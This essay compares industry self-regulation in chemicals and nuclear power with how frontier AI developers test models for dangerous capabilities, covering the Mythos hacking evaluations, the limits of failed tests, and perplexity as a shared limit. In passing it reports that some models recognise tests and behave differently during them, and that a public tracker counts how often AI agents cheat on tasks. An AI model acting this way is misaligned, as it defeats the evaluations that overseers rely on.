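Elliott and colleagues built a measure of how hazardous each site was. For every regulated chemical, they compared the largest amount the site held with the amount at which federal reporting rules began to apply. Each doubling above that threshold added one point, so a site holding one chemical at four times its threshold scored two. After adjusting for this score, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and chemical accidents. Sites with very high injury rates, above ten per 100 workers a year, may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but the difference could easily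 have been due to chance.

Only 53 of the linked facilities had an accident involving death, evacuation or major damage, so the study could have missed a real connection. Even so, it does not support treating a low injury rate as proof that a plant is safe from disaster. The panel that investigated the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, found that BP had mistakenly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

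This result is uncomfortable for an industry in which the feared event may never have happened. Frequent small harms are easy to count, but the count provides little evidence about the large harm until someone shows that they share causes.

### How far to trust the figures

The register's figures are not always as precise as they look. Plants supply them, and many are estimated rather than measured. The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* explains that a plant may use theoretical calculations or engineering estimates, or may subtract the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought and treat the difference as released.

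Fung and O'Rourke (2000), in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, report that in the programme's first decade the EPA inspected about 3% of companies a year and up to a third of plants failed to comply with the reporting rules. Some reported reductions involved no change in how a plant ran. For example, companies could lower the reported quantity by reclassifying on-site recycling as part of the production process. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that the readings did not always fall when companies reported large drops.

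Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. Journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found that the register listed alarming emissions that had caused no public outcry, then learned that the figures were all wrong. The EPA now contacts plants that report the largest releases or the largest changes from the year before. This should catch a misplaced decimal point but is less likely to catch a wrong figure that looks ordinary.

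Adjusting for a plant's size can also introduce errors. The TRI does not record how much a plant produces, only the ratio of this year's production to last year's. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and used these ratios to estimate plant size in earlier years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that the ratios are unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. If a plant had 400 employees in 1996, a ratio of 0.8 implies that it had the equivalent of 500 the year before, while a ratio of 8 implies 50. If nobody caught the error, the plant's emissions would appear very high for its size in 1995 and then seem to fall sharply within a year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employee numbers instead, but these are also an imperfect measure of output.

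Random errors of this kind mostly make it harder to detect a real difference between members and non-members, which is a reason for caution in interpreting a result of "no significant difference". Errors that differ between the two groups are worse, because they can make a difference appear where none exists.

### Disputes about toxicity

Any weighted total also depends on a judgement about which chemicals are dangerous. King and Lenox compared their weights with two other systems and found correlations of only 0.43 and 0.13, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their findings did not change when they used the system that agreed least with theirs.

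The EPA's toxicity weights range from 0.02 to 1.4 billion, according to its *RSEI Toxicity Weights*, so a few chemicals can dominate a plant's total. For a chemical that causes cancer when inhaled, the EPA calculates the weight by dividing the estimated cancer risk from a given exposure by a fixed constant, so a new risk estimate changes the weight proportionally.

Ethylene oxide is a gas that chemical plants produce and hospitals' suppliers use to sterilise equipment. In 2016 the EPA concluded that it was 30 times more toxic to adults than previously thought, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an American environmental group. If a chemical's cancer weight rises thirtyfold, a plant that emits only that chemical will look thirty times dirtier even if it releases the same amount as before.

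The American Chemistry Council, which created Responsible Care when it was called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, disputes the new estimate. In a letter to California's regulators, the council argued that relying on the EPA's value produces standards stricter than the science supports (American Chemistry Council, 2026). California had reviewed the question itself and proposed a value very similar to the EPA's, as Borst (2026) reports in *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise*. The council's president has also called for the government to abolish the EPA programme that produced the estimate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026). The EPA takes its toxicity weights from that programme wherever it can.

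The council may have honest scientific objections, since toxicology involves a lot of uncertainty, but it also represents the companies that would look cleaner if the toxicity weight were lowered. Even when instruments can measure how much of a chemical is emitted, the parties can disagree by a factor of 30 about how harmful it is.

### Who made the measurement possible

Congress required the chemical industry to disclose the figures that exposed Responsible Care's weak results. Fung and O'Rourke note that the industry's association sued the EPA in 1994 over the addition of some 300 chemicals to the register. Without the register, outsiders would have had only the companies' self-assessments and the association's assurance that things were improving. King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to publish so much data.

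Publishing the figures may have reduced pollution by itself. Reported releases and transfers of the listed chemicals fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1995, and Fung and O'Rourke attribute much of the drop to the register. In their account, residents and campaigners used the figures to find the worst polluters and shame them into improving, while other companies cleaned up to avoid being targeted next. They admit that the register's effect is hard to isolate, because other regulations also played a part and some reductions were only on paper. If they are right, the pressure came from outside the industry and fell on Responsible Care members and non-members alike.

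Responsible Care's managers had the same emissions figures as everyone else. They could have ranked members by toxic releases, set targets and expelled companies that missed them, but they did not. The figures gave evidence to the informed outsiders whom King and Lenox recommend, but could not substitute for penalties. Critics of AI developers have less information, because no law requires developers to publish a measure of dangerous capability that can be compared across companies, as pounds of arsenic can.

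A government can also suspend the rules that make emissions visible. In 2024 the EPA ordered many chemical plants to monitor the air at their boundaries for ethylene oxide and five other pollutants. In July 2025 President Trump exempted 52 plants from the rule for two years, and a year later he exempted 20 more. One of the first 52 was the Indorama plant in Port Neches, Texas, which reports emitting more ethylene oxide to the air than any other site in the country.

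In August 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project and two research teams used their own instruments in the area for five days and measured average concentrations of 50 to 172 parts per trillion at three residential sites. Those levels were 4 to 16 times the 11 parts per trillion that corresponds to the EPA's upper limit for acceptable cancer risk. That figure assumes lifetime exposure, so a five-day reading is only a rough guide. The same month, *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that the EPA had left its cancer risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data. The agency still publishes the raw pollution figures, but residents who want to know what they mean for their health have to find someone else to work it out.

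## How nuclear operators detect danger before an accident

A chemical plant releases substances every day, so outsiders can track the amount. Nuclear operators mainly fear a meltdown, in which a reactor's core overheats until the fuel melts. Most operators have never experienced one, and meltdowns are far too rare to show how safely a plant is being run.

Suppose the target is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year, and 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. By the rule of three, those 1,000 reactor-years rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000 per reactor per year, thirty times the target. The same 100 reactors would need to run for 300 years without core damage to confirm the target.

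Operators and regulators watch for problems that are smaller and more common than accidents, and for faults in the equipment meant to stop accidents.

### What the regulator counts

The best-known indicator is the scram, an emergency shutdown that stops the nuclear reaction within seconds. A scram means the protection system worked, but something usually went wrong first, and the plant then depends on its cooling equipment. By the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tracking automatic scrams along with safety-system failures, forced outages, workers' radiation doses and several other indicators, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Radiation doses matter for workers' health, and high doses can also indicate leaks or badly planned maintenance.

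In 2000 the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines indicators like these with inspectors' findings and puts every reactor in one of five categories. Reactors in the top category get the standard amount of inspection, those in lower categories get more, and a reactor in the bottom category can lose its licence. The NRC set the passing mark for many indicators at a level that about 95% of the industry would meet, based on performance in 1997 and 1998.

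About three-quarters of plants were in the top category in the first year, and all were by the end of 2019. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025. A grade that nearly every plant earns can identify a plant in serious trouble, but it reveals little about differences among the rest.

Operators report much of the data themselves under an industry guideline. The NRC and the industry hold regular public meetings to settle questions about what the guideline means. The Toxics Release Inventory also relies on self-reporting by companies, but the NRC keeps its own inspectors permanently at the plants.

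### From a broken part to the chance of a meltdown

A count of faults is hard to interpret, because a broken pump may be trivial or may have been the last safeguard against a meltdown. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how much each fault matters. They list the events that could start an accident and the equipment and human actions that could stop it, then map the possible combinations of successes and failures in a diagram called an event tree. They estimate how often each safeguard would fail and calculate the chance that all of them fail together.

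Engineers can use physics to narrow down what they have to consider. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Operators must therefore keep cooling the core, and many of the pumps that do this need electricity.

Consider an invented plant that loses its outside power supply once every 50 years on average. It has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing when needed. If neither works, a pump driven by the plant's own steam can still cool the core, but that pump fails 1 time in 20. These are the chances of each outcome after a loss of outside power:

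| Outcome | Both diesels in service | One diesel already broken |
|---|---|---|
| A diesel runs and the core stays cool | 0.9996 | 0.98 |
| No diesel runs, but the steam-driven pump works | 0.00038 | 0.019 |
| No diesel runs and the pump fails, so the core is damaged | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

Multiplying the bottom row by the yearly chance of losing outside power gives the yearly chance of core damage from this cause:

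- Both diesels in service: 0.02 × 0.00002 = 0.0000004, or 4 in 10 million
- One diesel already broken: 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

The broken diesel generator makes core damage fifty times as likely. If mechanics discover it has been broken for 90 days, about a quarter of a year, the fault added roughly 5 in a million to the plant's chance of core damage. That is true even if the outside power never failed and nobody noticed anything wrong during that time.

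The calculation assumes that the diesel generators fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood or bad fuel disables both, the chance of losing both rises from 4 in 10,000 to about 14 in 10,000, and the risk more than triples. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup generators of several reactors at once. Real risk assessments allow for shared causes of failure, but only those that engineers have thought of.

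### Minor faults on the way to a serious accident

A precursor is a minor event or fault that shows part of the path to a serious accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks precursors in two ways. For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of action but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage. An equipment fault counts as a precursor if it increased that chance by at least one in a million.

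The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a year of this work at the NRC. Operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 after a first screening, studied the other 24 and judged nine to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a fault that no event report covered.

How alarming an event looks is a poor guide to its risk. In March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The reactor scrammed, a diesel generator had to power some of the safety equipment, and the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out the fire. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, which was below its threshold for such an event at that plant, so it did not classify the fire as a precursor. It did classify an oil leak from a failed gasket on a diesel generator at FitzPatrick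 in New York State as a precursor, because the leak had exposed the plant to extra risk for 195 days.

Hunter counts 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, and that total shows no significant trend. Precursors involving diesel generators have recently become more frequent, with 16 in three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992. Hunter interprets the lack of any statistically significant increase as a sign that oversight is working. But with only about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase could easily go undetected.

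Precursors are also useless if nobody tells the people who need to know about them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve failure and the same mistake led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where nobody had warned the operators.

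INPO now requires its members to share such events, according to its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Plants must file a first record of the most urgent ones within six working days. INPO looks for patterns in the reports, and its two most serious types of alert contain recommendations that every member must act on. In 2024, for example, INPO analysed a rise in scrams and traced much of it to four systems, including those that supply water to make steam. It concluded that plants could not fix the problem without help from their head offices and suppliers.

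### Inside an INPO evaluation

A team visits each American plant about every two years. Some visits are full peer reviews by 18 to 25 experts under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart. The visits in between start with a core team of four, and INPO adjusts the team's size based on the plant's performance. Many of the visitors work for other utilities. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

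The INPO team studies the plant's data before visiting. On site, it watches people work and observes how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. It compares what it finds with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. It assesses both machinery and management, including whether the plant's leaders put safety first.

INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). In 1983, INPO began giving chief executives a private assessment of each plant, which it later turned into a number. By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

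The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive at a meeting, where it can also raise concerns it cannot yet prove. In the final report, the utility commits to specific corrections, and INPO later checks whether they worked. Between visits, an INPO employee responsible for about six plants watches their data for signs of decline.

A bad grade can also cost a utility money. Members of the utilities' collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), have told INPO to let NEIL see their evaluation reports. NEIL considers the grade when it sets insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. NEIL can therefore see how careful its customers are, as the insurer in Shavell's model needs to.

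If a utility does not respond to INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. The last step is suspension from INPO. INPO had not suspended any member by 2007, but it warned that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had resolved particular safety problems.

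INPO normally keeps its findings about a plant from the NRC. If it finds a violation that the utility must report by law, it tells the utility first and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't report it. It has rarely given the NRC its assessment of a whole plant.

### Performance since 1980

The regulator's figures show improvement but do not cover the whole period on one scale. In 1997 the NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, said the agency's indicators had shown continuing improvement for 12 years. The industry's figures go back further.

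| Measure | Earlier | Later | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors in the NRC's top category | About 75% in the system's first year | 95% in 2025 | Regulator |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns, whole fleet | 285 in 1988 | 44 in 2018 | Industry report |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor in a year (median) | 7.3 in 1980 | 0 in 2000 | Industry |
| Share of maximum output a reactor could produce (median) | 62.7% in 1980 | 91.1% in 2000 | Industry |

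INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and accident rates both fell by a factor of seven between the 1980s and 2007.

The industry has an interest in making these numbers look good, but unplanned shutdowns are hard to hide because each one takes a large power station off the grid. The plants clearly became more reliable, though it is less certain how much safer they became. According to NEI, the risk calculated with the NRC's models fell by a factor of three to seven at a range of plants. That calculation is based on better equipment and fewer mishaps, and the meltdown record is far too short to check it.

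### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so the nearest thing to a comparison group is the nuclear industry abroad. INPO's president told the Senate in 2019 that, by WANO's standards, the American industry was the best-performing in the world. But foreign plants have different regulators and owners, and WANO organises peer reviews for them too.

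Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998. Camacho reports that they found its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Any such model has to assume how the plants would have performed without INPO.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed new requirements on control rooms, training and emergency planning, and it later adopted risk assessment to guide what inspectors look at. NEI itself credits a strong regulator and risk assessment along with INPO.

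Operators also had a commercial reason to reduce scrams. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. The fall in scrams is therefore weak evidence that self-regulation can make companies take precautions that never pay for themselves, as is Responsible Care's better record on accidents than on emissions.

INPO keeps its grades confidential because it believes plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could use the results against them. The concern is reasonable, but confidentiality prevents independent researchers from testing whether plants with bad grades go on to have more precursors. INPO could run this test itself. Even a published count of good grades would be a poor measure of progress, because INPO has raised its standards over the years.

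INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the improvement, since its visits give operators expert criticism and a financial reason to act on it. But Ellis (2015), who used to run INPO, calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. The NRC now plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and its chair has justified this by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If government inspectors were responsible for much of the improvement, the plan is riskier than it looks.

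### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC explains that high temperatures and pressures can crack some of the alloys in a reactor, which lets cooling water seep out and evaporate. Boric acid in the water at Davis-Besse had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water at that spot. If it had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

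In 1993 the nuclear industry examined whether undetected leaks could badly corrode a reactor's lid. It concluded that this was unlikely because operators would detect a leak before much corrosion occurred, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The corrosion discovered at Davis-Besse in 2002 surprised both the industry and the NRC.

Warning signs had included rust clogging filters inside the reactor building and two cases of similar corrosion in 1987. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the findings of an NRC task force, which concluded that the corrosion was preventable. The task force found that the owner had not made sure safety problems got enough attention, that the NRC had failed to put together information it had or could have obtained, and that neither of them, nor the rest of the industry, had followed up properly on earlier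 experience.

Risk assessment also failed to prevent the problem at Davis-Besse. In late 2001, based partly on a risk estimate, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002 before inspecting the parts that turned out to be leaking. An event tree understates risk if it omits a route to disaster or assigns one too low a probability.

INPO's regular visits had not prevented the corrosion, and because the grades are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether INPO had marked the plant down. INPO later called the event a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and to investigate any abnormal condition that staff could not readily explain. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior NRC officials endorsed 49 of them, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner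 had fixed its organisational problems.

Davis-Besse is strong evidence against the idea that nuclear danger is easy to see. But once workers had uncovered the hole, nobody disputed that it was dangerous. Although experts had misjudged how likely such a hole was, they already agreed on what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water.

### What AI consortia could borrow

Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons for AI, four from nuclear power and four from aviation. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, and two to national regulators. They want voluntary initiatives to reduce AI risks without burdening companies excessively. Their evidence includes incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. For nuclear power, such evidence gives good reason to think that an industry body can supply expertise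 that a regulator lacks, but it cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

AI developers could copy some of INPO's methods fairly directly. A consortium could require members to report incidents within days. It could also send experts from other companies to evaluate members, present the results to chief executives in person and share its findings with an insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that governments require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer owned by its customers. Such an insurer would be similar to NEIL, although NEIL has INPO's evaluations to help it judge which members are riskier.

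INPO's grade would be harder for an AI consortium to copy. When INPO's inspectors find a leaking gasket on a diesel generator, they know why it matters, because the physics of a hot core is well understood and operators have long records of how often diesels fail. Ellis adds that American reactors use essentially identical technology and their operators have no trade secrets to protect from one another, so a fault at one plant is a useful warning to the rest. Engineers made a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown visible by combining instruments and known physics with a shared model of how accidents happen. Looking at a gasket alone would not reveal that risk, and at Davis-Besse engineers missed the danger when they misjudged one of the ways an accident could start. An AI consortium would need a comparable account of how a model's capabilities lead to harm before its inspectors could turn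 their findings into a grade that other experts would accept.

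## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Frontier developers are trying to build such an account. They imagine a disaster, work out what a model would have to do to help cause it, and run capability evaluations, tests meant to find out whether a model can do this. They then compare the results with their thresholds to decide whether the model needs more safeguards.

### From a threat to a verdict

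Hacking is a good example because several organisations tested the same model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. In its system card, a document reporting a model's test results, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have evaluated on cyber tasks", though only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as developing attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, quotes the passage in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence.

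The route from a threat to a decision looks roughly like this:

| Step | Example | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A criminal uses a model to break into a company's network | The important routes to harm are on the list |
| Threshold | The model significantly increases the risk of severe harm | People can agree on what "significantly" means |
| Test tasks | Complete a simulated attack from start to finish | The simulation resembles a real target |
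| Score | Mythos Preview completes 29.2% of runs, Mythos 5 36.7% | The model had a fair chance, and the test counts successes correctly |
| Verdict | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview | Attackers would gain a lot over the tools they already have |

The threshold in the table is OpenAI's general definition of a High capability, which includes no number. According to METR, most developers put less weight on benchmark scores than xAI and Magic do. Some thresholds also depend on a comparison. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model's help to what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it has reached the threshold.

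The scores in the table come from CyScenarioBench, which counts a run only if the model finishes the whole task. Other tests isolate one skill. ExploitGym gives a model descriptions of 898 real software flaws and tells it to use each one to run its own code on the target, with the standard defences switched off. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. A score of 60% could therefore be nearly perfect, so Epoch AI rescaled the results to account for this limit.

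The last step, reaching a verdict from the score, is the weakest. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. One simulation is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. But no security team was defending the network, and the model lost no points for setting off alarms, according to a passage from AISI's paper quoted by a commenter in *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

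The nuclear industry has records of diesel generator failures, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model that takes over an undefended network would also take over a defended one.

The gap is wider in biology because nobody can responsibly run the full experiment. Testers use substitutes, such as comparing a model's answers to long questions with experts' answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also ran uplift trials, which measure how much novices benefit from access to a model. Someone still has to infer from such results whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

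### What a failed test rules out

One successful break-in shows that a model can breach a simulated network. The tester learns much less from repeated failure, because a success rate too low to notice in testing may still be high enough for a patient attacker. By the rule of three, no successes in 300 independent attempts means that the true success rate is probably below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

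The 1% limit also applies only to the prompt, tools and model version tested. A better prompt or a larger budget might produce a success on the next attempt. METR found that seven of the twelve safety frameworks include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. Versions of the same model can also differ in capability. The early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the April version was much stronger.

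Many published tests involve far fewer than 300 attempts. On AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. A model that fails ten times could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. The difference between Mythos Preview and any one of the other models could easily be luck, though the failure of all the others is stronger evidence of a real difference.

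Even the meaning of "success rate" varies. For some tests, OpenAI counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, while AISI averages over single attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score 10% by AISI's method and about 81% by OpenAI's (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

Some models also recognise tests and behave differently during them, so a failure in the test may not mean a failure outside it.

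*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without being as capable as the people they are inspecting. Testing a model's hacking ability is harder in this respect, because the tester has to know what good hacking looks like and how to get the model to attempt it.

A low score on CyberGym, another hacking test, may partly reflect a misunderstanding of the task. The test gives a model a description of a flaw in a program and tells it to write code that crashes the program. Epoch AI suspects that the instructions do not make clear enough that the model must use that particular flaw. Anthropic reports that frontier models can cause a crash at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts.

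### A dispute about hacking ability

Several sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe. One sceptic complained that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos themselves (quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had helped publicise the alarm, later put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at "50/50" (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

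Epoch AI's June review separated the skill of finding software flaws from that of developing exploits, which are ways of using a flaw to attack. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

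According to Epoch AI, much of the disagreement arose because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, while others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The second problem is easier to see from how such an index works. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the general version, explains that it puts models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. In a simple form of the method, a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability:

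P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose one model has an ability of 3 and another 5. On an easy test (difficulty 0), they score 95% and 99% and look almost the same. On a hard test (difficulty 4), they score 27% and 73%. People who looked only at the older, easier tests missed a gap that newer, harder tests revealed.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because no benchmark that tested only this skill was still hard enough. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving out access, included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the surge may be the result of far higher spending on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI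 concluded that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Anthropic was right about exploits, but its claim about finding flaws remains doubtful. The dispute went deeper than the one over ethylene oxide, where both sides could at least agree on how many pounds a plant had released. Even so, an outside organisation resolved a good part of it in about two months, using better tests and a clearer question.

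### Capabilities that nobody expected

A capability can also go unnoticed because nobody thought to test for it. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Like an event tree, this analysis will leave out unforeseeable paths.

Researchers have long argued about how sudden new capabilities are. In the early 2020s, some reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, a 2023 paper, attributed many of these jumps to the metric. If a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement can look like a leap. Imagine a 32-step attack that works only if every step does:

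| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A researcher who tracked the left-hand column would see gradual progress and could have predicted the later figures, while one who tracked the right-hand column would see a model go from almost useless to dangerous. Both measurements would be correct. The jump comes from using a metric that counts only complete success, but that is also all that matters to the victim of an attack. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader similarly objected that the impact of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had nothing to do with its score on a standard test of text prediction.

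Mythos Preview revived the argument over whether AI progress has broken from its trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* claims that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but calls the renewed ability to build larger models effectively a break in itself.

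AI progress seems to have sped up overall. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming around April 2024. But faster general progress is different from the sudden arrival of a particular skill, and the index is of little help in predicting which skill will come next.

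Recent evidence suggests that developers cannot foresee which specific capabilities their models will gain. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts that models will soon gain further transformative capabilities but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

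### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Pachocki's answer is to track something more general than a list of dangers. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which it reads in small pieces called tokens. Perplexity measures how well it predicts them. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

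In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

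Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

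Using perplexity doesn't require guessing which dangers to test for, and the measure has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit based only on computing power would miss.

In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and published the company's own curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

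Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show how much the first drawback matters. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole using 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, but halving the speed could still be worthwhile.

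Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov corrected for the difference, but developers would need to agree on a correction and a shared set of test texts.

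### A public tracker of cheating

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on its tasks.

Neither measure is quite an emissions register for AI:

| | Toxics Release Inventory | Perplexity | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The plants | The developers | An outside company |
| What they measure | Pounds of toxic chemicals released | Skill at predicting text | How often agents cheat |
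| Comparable across companies | Yes, after weighting for toxicity | Only with shared texts and a correction for tokens | Yes, on the same scenarios |
| Required by law | Yes | No | No |

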